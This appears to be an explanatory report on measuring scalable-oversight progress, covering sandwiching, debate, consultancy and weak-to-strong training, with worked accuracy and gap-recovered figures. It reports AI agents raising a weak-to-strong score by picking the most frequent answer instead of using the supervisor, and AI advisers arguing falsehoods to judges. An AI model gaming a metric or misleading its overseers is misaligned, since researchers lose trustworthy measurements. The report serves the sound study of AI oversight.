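# How progress in scalable oversight is measured

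## What is being measured, and in which experiments

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. The term has had two senses. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making good use of limited human supervision during training, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most experiments use the later sense.

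Developers today train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. If raters reward whatever looks right, training will produce outputs that look right but may be wrong. Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of which use AI to help the supervisor, but *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using one in production. The evidence on whether they work therefore comes from experiments.

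### Scoring what nobody can check

Oversight matters most on questions that nobody can check, so nobody can score the overseer on them either. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, says that researchers want to know they are doing a better job on tasks where they do not know what a better job would be.

Experimenters usually pick questions whose answers they already know. They keep these answers (the ground truth) from the judge, the person or weaker model that oversees the stronger AI and gives the verdict. The judge follows a protocol, a fixed procedure for getting help from the stronger AI or questioning it. The experimenters then compare the judge's verdicts with the known answers.

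Each experiment is only an analogy for overseeing a superhuman model, so experimenters have to guard against the ways it differs from the real case. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Except in one comparison run, they used the answers only for measurement, because a developer who had such answers in a real case would train on them and would not need a judge. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a subtler difference in their own work, where they checked their methods against the ground truth many times during development, which nobody overseeing a superhuman model could do. However, they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process.

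The best-known design of this kind is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues were the first to try. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any technique they like, without help from the experts, who only mark the final result. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. If clinicians then confirm that the advice is sound, there is some reason to trust the technique on tasks where no expert is more capable than the model. In the full version, the non-experts may retrain the model, and the researchers revise the technique and repeat the exercise until it works on the first attempt,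 before any marking. Bowman and colleagues let participants only chat with a fixed model, and used the stored answers of two existing tests instead of experts. Stored answers have since become normal, though *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still defines success by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

### The protocols

In the simplest condition, direct answering, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and picks an answer without help. When a question depends on a source text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, test judges both with and without the text. Performance without the text is the floor, and performance with it is the ceiling, the best that could reasonably be expected of a judge who has to rely on others for the text's contents.

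In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers, usually over a set number of rounds, and a judge then chooses between them. The AIs may speak simultaneously or in turn, and some versions let the judge ask questions. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth, because an equally able opponent can refute its lies.

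*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison without an opponent, called consultancy, to find out what the opponent contributes to debate. The judge questions a single adviser, whom the experimenters have told which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half of the time. This report calls this version assigned consultancy. Michael and colleagues assigned the answer at random for two reasons. They wanted a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater deals with one unreliable source and cannot tell when it is misleading. They also wanted debate and consultancy to start from the same odds, with each answer 50% likely to be right before anyone speaks.

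In practice, however, an AI adviser chooses its own answer instead of having one assigned at random, and it will often be right. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself. In open debate, one debater does this and the other argues against it. To study these versions in 2024, Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned sessions, keeping those in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own, instead of running new ones.

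More recent work has loosened the roles further. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model writes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use one model as both generator and critic, and training rewards it for winning. A weaker judge votes eight times on each solution, the generator earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the rest. The judge now accepts or rejects one answer instead of choosing between two, which affects the scoring. A judge who guesses between two answers is right 50% of the time, but a judge who accepts every solution will score well if most of them are correct.

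Weak-to-strong training, the set-up of Burns and colleagues, gives the supervisor no help whatever. It runs as follows:

1. The researchers train a small model on true answers. It becomes the weak supervisor and labels a fresh set of examples, making mistakes as it goes.
2. They train a much stronger model on those flawed labels.
3. They train another copy of the strong model on true answers, to serve as the ceiling.

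Researchers hope the student in step 2 will outperform its teacher, because it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only need to draw it out. The set-up is cheap because it needs no human participants, and it works with any pair of models. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why its results may overstate how well the method would work with human supervisors and future models. First, weak models may make different mistakes from humans, and a future model may be much better at imitating human mistakes than today's models are at imitating those of small models. Second, today's strong models were trained on a great deal of expert human writing, so their knowledge may be unusually easy to draw out.

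### QuALITY, the reading test

Much of the evidence on debate comes from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About three quarters of the questions concern stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. The question writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and earned bonuses for questions that were difficult but fair.

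Two groups then tested the questions. One read the text without a time limit, while the other had 40 seconds to skim or search it and five more seconds to answer. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong, it went into the hard subset, which holds almost exactly half of the dataset. This filter is valuable for debate experiments because a single quotation can settle a question that a keyword search can answer. The majority vote of new readers with unlimited time was correct on 93.5% of a sample of questions, and on 89.1% of the hard questions in that sample. Later studies use these figures as the expert's score.

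Michael and colleagues turned the test into an oversight problem by hiding the story from the judge. The debaters read it, and the judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote. Software confirms that each quotation is word for word, but the judge has no guarantee that the debaters select passages fairly or explain them accurately. Each question keeps two of its four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. One round can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

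The debaters in that study were mostly human, many of them from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters instead. Its debates had three rounds and a limit of 900 words on the whole transcript, and a tool marked quotations as verified or unverified. In Bowman and colleagues' earlier experiment with QuALITY, participants could look at the story, but for only five minutes, and had a chat assistant. Two accuracies reported "on QuALITY" may therefore come from judges working under very different conditions.

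A deeper objection is that the judge's ignorance is artificial. Giving the judge the story removes most of the problem, but nobody can give a judge the reasoning ability of a superhuman system. Kenton and colleagues made this point in 2024 and added tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of debate's success on hidden stories comes from fetching evidence for the judge, and less of it from better checking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hide no text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, and recruited judges from outside those fields. This looks closer to the real problem, but it makes the gap in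 knowledge harder to control, since some judges will have heard of the topic and others will hold firm but false beliefs about it.

### One experiment, several answers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge in an experiment of this kind answers 60% of the questions correctly alone and 75% with an AI's help. The AI alone answers 80% correctly, and an expert 90%. How much progress has the protocol made?

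- Accuracy rose by 75 − 60 = 15 points.
- The judge began 30 points short of the expert and gained 15, so the protocol closed half the gap.
- The assisted judge did 5 points worse than the AI alone.

All of these figures are correct and come from the same data, yet they could support either a favourable or an unfavourable account of the result. The last line is the least favourable, because a judge who simply accepted every AI answer would have scored 80%, higher than the judge's 75%. Research on human–AI teams uses the standard of complementarity, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes as a combination that outperforms either party alone, and which depends on the two making different mistakes. If the judge's errors and the AI's were independent, both would be wrong on only 8% of the questions (0.4 × 0.2), so a perfect method of deciding whom to believe would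 reach 92%. One defence of the 75% is that the AI's 80% is relevant only while the AI is trying to answer correctly, and oversight exists for the case where it may not be.

Researchers score oversight in four ways. Many score the judge's accuracy, because the purpose of oversight is to reach correct verdicts. Others score the share of the gap to expert performance that a method closes, usually called performance gap recovered (PGR), so that easy and hard tasks can be compared. Others score the judge's stated confidence, because a supervisor who knows when it is guessing can avoid the worst mistakes. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores the reward for honesty, which is how much more an AI earns from the judge by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. The invented experiment can't be scored in the last two ways, because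 nobody in it recorded the judge's confidence or had the AI argue both sides.

Four disputes arise whichever of these views one takes. One is over which baseline to use. The gain is 15 points if the baseline is the unaided judge and minus 5 if it is the unaided AI. Other possible baselines include a judge with a one-sided adviser and, in the work of Carro and colleagues, the judge's belief just before the debate.

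A judge's accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. A judge who accepts every answer scores 80% when the AI chooses its own answers and is right 80% of the time, but 50% under assigned consultancy, where the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore replace plain accuracy with the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones, so that a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.

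Small samples are an equally serious problem. If each condition in the invented experiment had covered 100 separate questions, the number Bowman and colleagues used, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain would run from about 2 to 28 points. The 5-point deficit against the AI alone could easily be due to chance.

The remaining dispute is about what happens when somebody optimises for the score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set teams of AI agents to invent weak-to-strong training methods, scored by the share of the gap they closed. On the mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. Choosing that answer raises the score without using the weak supervisor at all.

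## Accuracy of judges with and without AI help

Accuracy is the simplest of the four measures. Experimenters count how often the judge's verdict matches the ground truth, with help and without it, and subtract:

accuracy gain = accuracy with help − accuracy without help

The argument for measuring judges' accuracy is that it affects training. When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, each wrong verdict rewards a bad answer or penalises a good one, regardless of the judge's reasoning. A protocol that yields more correct verdicts therefore gives the model a better training signal, which is the purpose of oversight.

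The measure also requires only the ground truth and one verdict per question. Experimenters don't have to estimate the best reachable score, ask the judge for probabilities or make the AI argue both sides. The results are easy to interpret, since a gain of 15 percentage points means 15 more correct verdicts per 100 questions. Judges' own reports of whether the AI helped them would be even easier to collect, but they are unreliable. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that participants grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

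### A person with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues picked two tests on which they expected their model to beat an ordinary person but still often make mistakes. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY with the five-minute limit, which is not enough time to read the story. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

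The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each test. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting with the model, then a different 100 alone. They could ask the model anything, and could restart the conversation if they suspected the model was confidently wrong. After every question, the interface showed them the right answer. Because the assisted questions came first, anything participants learned would have raised their unaided scores and made the gain from assistance look smaller.

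| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four people, each with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

With AI help, the average person gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both. The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 36 points, but this is a panel result, the difference between confidence-weighted votes on QuALITY without help (50.0%) and with it (86.0%).

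These figures exclude one participant from each test. The two scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the other participants and the model. Bowman and colleagues reasoned that someone who already outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert, which the design requires. They also acknowledged that excluding such people makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help does nothing.

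"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" concludes that both tests suit sandwiching experiments, and that models of the time could help people with questions that neither could answer reliably alone. It explicitly does not conclude that chatting with a model would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems, for six reasons. The questions were unambiguous and multiple-choice, and nobody retrained the model. Participants saw the right answers as they went, so they never had to decide whether their method was reliable, which is a large part of the real problem. Chatting reveals only what a model will say when asked. The exclusions created a selection effect. Participants sometimes accepted plausible falsehoods and gave wrong answers with high confidence. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on the task.

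Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and raised a different doubt after finding that, on MMLU, assisted participants were less likely to be right when their conversation went beyond a single turn. This could be because people talk longer about hard questions, but it is also consistent with participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. With that strategy, a person and a model can be more accurate together than either is alone, even if nobody checks the model's reasoning. The advantage will shrink as models come to know whatever the person knows. That strategy doesn't explain the QuALITY results, because participants there had a text to search.

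For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, and the researchers arranged for the model's own answer to be right on exactly three of them. Talking with GPT-3.5 raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, a gain almost as large as the one on MMLU. But the model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

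### Debate and the single adviser

Michael and colleagues ran a debate experiment in 2023, after two earlier experiments with short debates had found no benefit to judges. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, but the judges were always human. Each debater's speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. A lone consultant got twice as much, so a round of consultancy had the same amount of text as a round of debate. The judge chose when to end the session.

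The study included 413 sessions. With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, they were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, and the study detected no difference. No judges worked unaided, but most began close to 50–50, so all four figures are well above what they could have managed alone.

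Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the participants changed in between. Some of the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy could therefore reflect who was arguing, although the researchers ran partial checks for this.

A consultancy accuracy combines sessions with honest and dishonest advisers. Khan and colleagues define it as the plain average of the two cases:

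consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the adviser argues for the right answer + accuracy when the adviser argues for the wrong answer)

A judge who believes every adviser scores 50%, so to do better the judge must sometimes tell honest advisers from dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues ran both assignments to get this even split between honest and dishonest advisers. Some human judges still met more honest advisers than others, so the team scored each judge by averaging their accuracy with honest advisers and their accuracy with dishonest ones. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers at random and counted correct verdicts over all sessions, which gives nearly the same result.

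Splitting the average by whether the consultant was honest also explains the odd result for GPT-4. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants, and the overall 74% implies roughly 88% with honest ones. With GPT-4 the pattern reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can recognize a badly told lie but always have some doubt about an honest adviser. The 80% for AI consultancy is therefore weak evidence about how judges would do against a model that lies well. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. More than a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for humans.

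Khan and colleagues set out to get better debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that a second model predicted the judge would find most persuasive. They measured accuracy for human judges and for language models in the same role:

- Model judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with assigned consultancy and 76% with debate.
- Human judges were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with assigned consultancy and 88% with debate.

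Debate therefore raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges, while a single adviser (consultancy) raised it by 18 points for humans and only 6 for models. The human figures for the two protocols come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges on 47 questions. The 60% baseline for humans is less reliable because it comes from a separate experiment that started three weeks later and used 24 other questions, so some of their 28-point gain could be due to a difference in difficulty. This problem doesn't affect the 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy.

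Khan and colleagues also tested what produced the gain. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate than in the normal debate when the model debaters could argue but not quote from the story, and much more accurate when they could quote but not argue. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing the right passages, while the arguments seem to have helped the dishonest debater mislead it. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

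Newer models have long since replaced the assistant of 2022, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, both as advisers and as judges. An accuracy of 76% or 88% describes one pairing of judge and debater on one kind of question. Newer models could raise or lower it, since they are better at both finding evidence and misleading.

### Gains reported since 2025

Accuracy gain is still a common headline result, though newer studies often measure it differently. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked each judge for a verdict before and after the session. This compares the same person's answers to the same question, which avoids the problem with Khan and colleagues' baseline. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.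 Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 assigned consultancies.

Carro and colleagues used the same before-and-after design in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and 507 human participants spread over five conditions. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below chance, and the experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Judges who abandoned their beliefs and guessed would have reached about 50%, so part of the 16-point gain could have occurred without any help from the debate. Comparing the two groups' final accuracy gives debate a smaller lead of 9 points.

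Model judges in the same study mostly started with much higher accuracy and gained less. When given no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. A judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points but can lose many more, so gains from different starting points are hard to compare.

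*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to everyday practice, in which raters check single sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and gave people only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, that it was least sure about. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combined accuracy across all the sentences was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people could see the search results and quotations the AI had gathered, but not its reasoning or verdict. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used for scoring, which slightly inflates the combined score, but the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

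The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate. An accuracy gain from AI help is always relative to how accurate the judge was without it at the time.

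Some recent work uses the same subtraction to measure whether a weak supervisor's comments can improve a strong model's work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. These figures don't measure whether the weaker model could tell good answers from bad ones. The comparison also includes no run in which the strong model revises without a critique, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

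### What a percentage leaves out

Two equally accurate protocols can require very different amounts of labour. In Michael and colleagues' study, debates between humans averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0. Overall the debates were about two thirds as long and used about 61% as much quoted evidence, so accuracy alone understates their advantage. Gains in accuracy can also come from extra labour. Khan and colleagues raised the accuracy of human judges in debates from 88% to as much as 98% by pooling the verdicts of up to six people, which takes up to six times the labour. A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues was expensive but produced no gain in accuracy. They paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 a question to spend about 20 minutes researching an AI's answer online. Those who also got research suggestions from the AI scored 73% and the others 74%, while the AI's own answers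 were right 75% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A judge who is 51% sure of an answer counts the same as one who is 99% sure of it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Michael and colleagues gave judges a score that rewards well-placed confidence and penalizes extra rounds. The average judge of GPT-4's debates was right 78% of the time but would have scored higher by declaring 50–50 at the start and stopping.

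The most serious omission is which way the errors fall. Rahman and colleagues' result for consultancy looks like almost no effect, a drop of 1.4 points. Their breakdown by whether the consultant was right makes it possible to recompute the two halves:

| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for a falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |
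| All consultancies | 448 | 61% | 60% |

The consultant had a large effect on what judges believed, but it pushed them towards the truth and away from it by nearly equal amounts, so the effect is not visible in the bottom row alone.

A judge who accepts or rejects a single piece of work can make two kinds of error, approving faulty work and rejecting sound work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies AI help with checking legal requirements, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, and reports the two errors separately for each requirement. It also compares the accuracy of the person alone, the assistant alone and the two together. Help raised accuracy most on requirements where the assistant was much better than the unaided person, and users caught most of the AI's mistakes despite some over-reliance.

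In a study of debate by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped judges in three of five model pairings. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The researchers argue that reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because a model in training only misses a reward when its good work is rejected, but learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable when its bad work is approved.

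## The share of the gap to expert performance closed

Researchers who want to compare tasks divide the judge's gain in accuracy by the gap between the judge's starting accuracy and an expert's. A ten-point gain closes less than a quarter of the gap if the judge started at 50% and the expert scores 95%, but most of it if the judge started at 80% and the expert scores 92%. The same effort also gains more points when the starting score is lower, as *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) warns in its comparison of a model's progress on easier and harder skills.

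Measuring the share of the gap closed, rather than the points gained, can change how two results compare. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on science questions labelled by each of two supervisors. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was right 64.7% of the time, and its student reached 77.9%, a gain of 13.2 points. Qwen-1.8B was right 83.8% of the time, and its student reached 88.1%, a gain of 4.3 points. The same 14-billion-parameter model scored 93.4% when trained on the true answers, so the possible gains were 28.7 points with GPT-2 and 9.6 with Qwen-1.8B. Both students closed about 45% of the gap.

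So the training method worked about equally well with both supervisors, which the raw gains alone would not have shown. But the student that is right 88% of the time is still the better one to rely on. A normalised score measures how much of the available improvement a method achieved, not whether the result is good enough to use.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard normalised score is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues defined for their weak-to-strong experiments:

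PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (ceiling performance − weak performance)

The three terms are the test scores of the small supervisor, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the strong model trained on true answers. None of the models had trained on the test examples. Burns and colleagues treat the third score, the ceiling, as a measure of everything the strong model knows about the task.

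A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on true labels instead of flawed ones. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. In theory, plain training on weak labels should produce such a student, given unlimited data. A positive PGR means the student learned the task without learning all of the supervisor's errors.

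Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, with models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Plain training on weak labels | With the most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
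| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher |

The remedy differed for each task. On the language tasks, the researchers added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. In chess, the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on up to the largest. For chatbot answers, they first trained the strong model to predict the text of the answers, without using data on which ones people had preferred.

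The chatbot result is the most relevant to oversight, because RLHF depends on a model that predicts human preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They describe their remedies as proofs of concept, since none worked in every setting. The confidence term slightly reduced the performance of smaller students, and the chain of intermediate models helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on chatbot answers.

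They also found that students often got worse late in training, as they began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks. But finding that point requires the true answers, so they report the gain as a diagnostic and don't count early stopping as a method.

### The same ratio for judges

The formula works for any experiment with a floor and a ceiling. For a judge, the weak performance is accuracy without help, and the weak-to-strong performance is accuracy with help. Khan and colleagues did not calculate the ratio, but their debate results are enough to calculate it. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both model and human judges, which looks like the same amount of progress.

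| Judges | Alone | With debate | Ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 0.62 |
| Humans | 60% | 88% | 89% | 0.97 |
| Humans, perfect score as ceiling | 60% | 88% | 100% | 0.70 |

According to the second row, debate helped human judges almost as much as reading the story would have. That would be a remarkable result, but it depends on a ceiling for human accuracy that Khan and colleagues did not measure. For model judges, they measured the ceiling by giving the judge the full story, and it scored 92.5%. For humans, they used the 89% that readers with unlimited time had scored on the hard half of QuALITY. But they kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly, so their set was easier than the one on which the readers scored 89%. They acknowledge that 89% is a lower bound on the ceiling.

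The real human ceiling is therefore somewhere between 89% and 100%, and the share of the gap closed is between 0.70 and 0.97. If people with the story did as well as the model with the story, the share would be 28/32.5, or 0.86. Under any of these ceilings, debate closed a larger share of the gap for humans than for models, because both made the same gain but humans started higher. With a perfect score as the ceiling for both, the shares are 0.70 for humans and 0.53 for models, which doesn't support the claim that debate closed nearly the whole gap for humans.

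The human baseline of 60% is also uncertain, because it came from different questions. This hardly affects the most favourable figure, which assumes a ceiling of 89%. If the true baseline were 50% or 70%, the share closed under that ceiling would still be about 0.97 or 0.95. Under a ceiling of 100%, it would be 0.76 or 0.60. When the assisted score is close to the assumed ceiling, the accuracy of the share closed depends almost entirely on whether that ceiling is right.

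### How well the ceiling was measured

The ceiling is measured by experiment, and underestimating it makes every method look better. A side experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on how the ceiling is measured. They used true answers in two ways to try to get the best performance from strong models. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged, averaged 72% accuracy. Retraining the whole model raised the average to 82%.

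If a supervisor scores 62% on those tasks and a student scores 70%, the student has recovered 8 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the 82% ceiling, a PGR of 0.4. A researcher who had tried only the probe would have reported 8 of 10 points, or 0.8, for the same student.

Burns and colleagues avoided a version of this error in their work on chatbot answers. Their extra training on the text of the answers also improved the ceiling model, which learned from true preferences, so they gave that model the same extra training before calculating PGR. With the old ceiling, part of the reported improvement would have come from the strong model's extra training rather than from better use of weak labels.

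Sometimes two ceilings are both defensible but measure different things. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies models that learn to predict preferences from weak labels in one domain and are then applied to another. It reports the shortfall in points rather than as a share of the gap. With the paper's own method, ANCHOR, students were 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels from the new domain, but only 0.23 points below one trained on true labels from the old domain.

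The other 5.22 points were lost in moving to a new domain, and perfect labels in the old domain would not have prevented that loss. The 0.23 measures how much harm the weak labels did, but the full 5.45 is more useful for deciding whether to use the student in the new domain. A single PGR can be calculated with only one of these ceilings, and a reader who saw only the ratio could not tell which.

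### Students that do worse than their teachers

PGR can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when training on weak labels leaves the strong model less accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues almost never saw negative values, but their supervisors labelled the same kind of material that those supervisors had been trained on.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested a supervisor on unfamiliar data. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on clear photographs. It labelled photographs degraded by one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog or digital noise, and a stronger image model learned from those labels. The researchers compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. In one version of the experiment, the stronger model recovered about 74% of the gap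 on clear photographs but did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

The figure of 11 is less reliable than it looks, because Jeon and colleagues averaged the PGRs from two versions of the experiment that gave different results. With an off-the-shelf AlexNet, the student did worse on 6 corruptions. When they retrained AlexNet's final layer, it did worse on 14, mostly by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The finding that the students gained very little is more robust. With the off-the-shelf AlexNet, PGR was below 10% on 16 of the 19 corruptions, although the gap to the ceiling was at least 15 points on all 19, so the strong model could have done far better than it did when trained on the labels.

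People supervising a superhuman model will often have to judge things unlike anything they were trained on. A high PGR on familiar material is only weak evidence about performance in those cases.

PGR is sometimes above 1. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the students tested in their own domain scored 0.11 points higher on average than the models trained on true labels, which would make PGR slightly more than 1. A difference that small could be chance. A larger one would suggest that the experimenters had set the ceiling too low, or that the new method trains models better than the method used to set the ceiling.

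The formula breaks down if the ceiling is lower than the weak performance. Say the supervisor scores 70%, the strong model trained on true answers 68%, and the student 66%. The numerator is −4 and the denominator −2, so PGR is 2, which looks like a great success even though the student did worse than both. This can happen on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones even with true labels, and Burns and colleagues report that some of their language datasets behaved that way.

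### Comparing and averaging ratios

Even within one dataset, ranking methods by PGR can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Jeon and colleagues propose a method, RAVEN, in which the strong model learns which of several weak supervisors to rely on. On a set of satellite images, RAVEN with three supervisors had higher accuracy than a rival method (29.5% versus 28.7%) but a lower PGR (10.1% versus 13.2%).

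The likely reason is that Jeon and colleagues calculate each method's PGR from the average accuracy of its own supervisors, so the baselines differ. The rival method's supervisors had each specialised in part of the data, and the PGR formula implies that they averaged about 24% accuracy, against 26% for RAVEN's. The rival's student was less accurate than RAVEN's but had improved more on its supervisors. A researcher can thus raise PGR by choosing less accurate supervisors, provided the student's accuracy falls less than theirs.

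Averaging across tasks creates another problem, since a task with a tiny gap can dominate the result. Take two invented tasks:

| | Gap to ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 points | −2 points | −1.0 |
| Task B | 40 points | +20 points | 0.5 |
| Mean of the ratios | | | −0.25 |
| Total gain over total gap | 42 points | +18 points | 0.43 |

The method raised accuracy by 9 points on average, yet its mean PGR is negative. Extreme PGR values do occur in practice. When Jeon and colleagues tested one existing method on product reviews, accuracy fell by about 3.5 points, from 69.7% to 66.3%. Because the gap to the ceiling was only 1.6 points, PGR was −218%.

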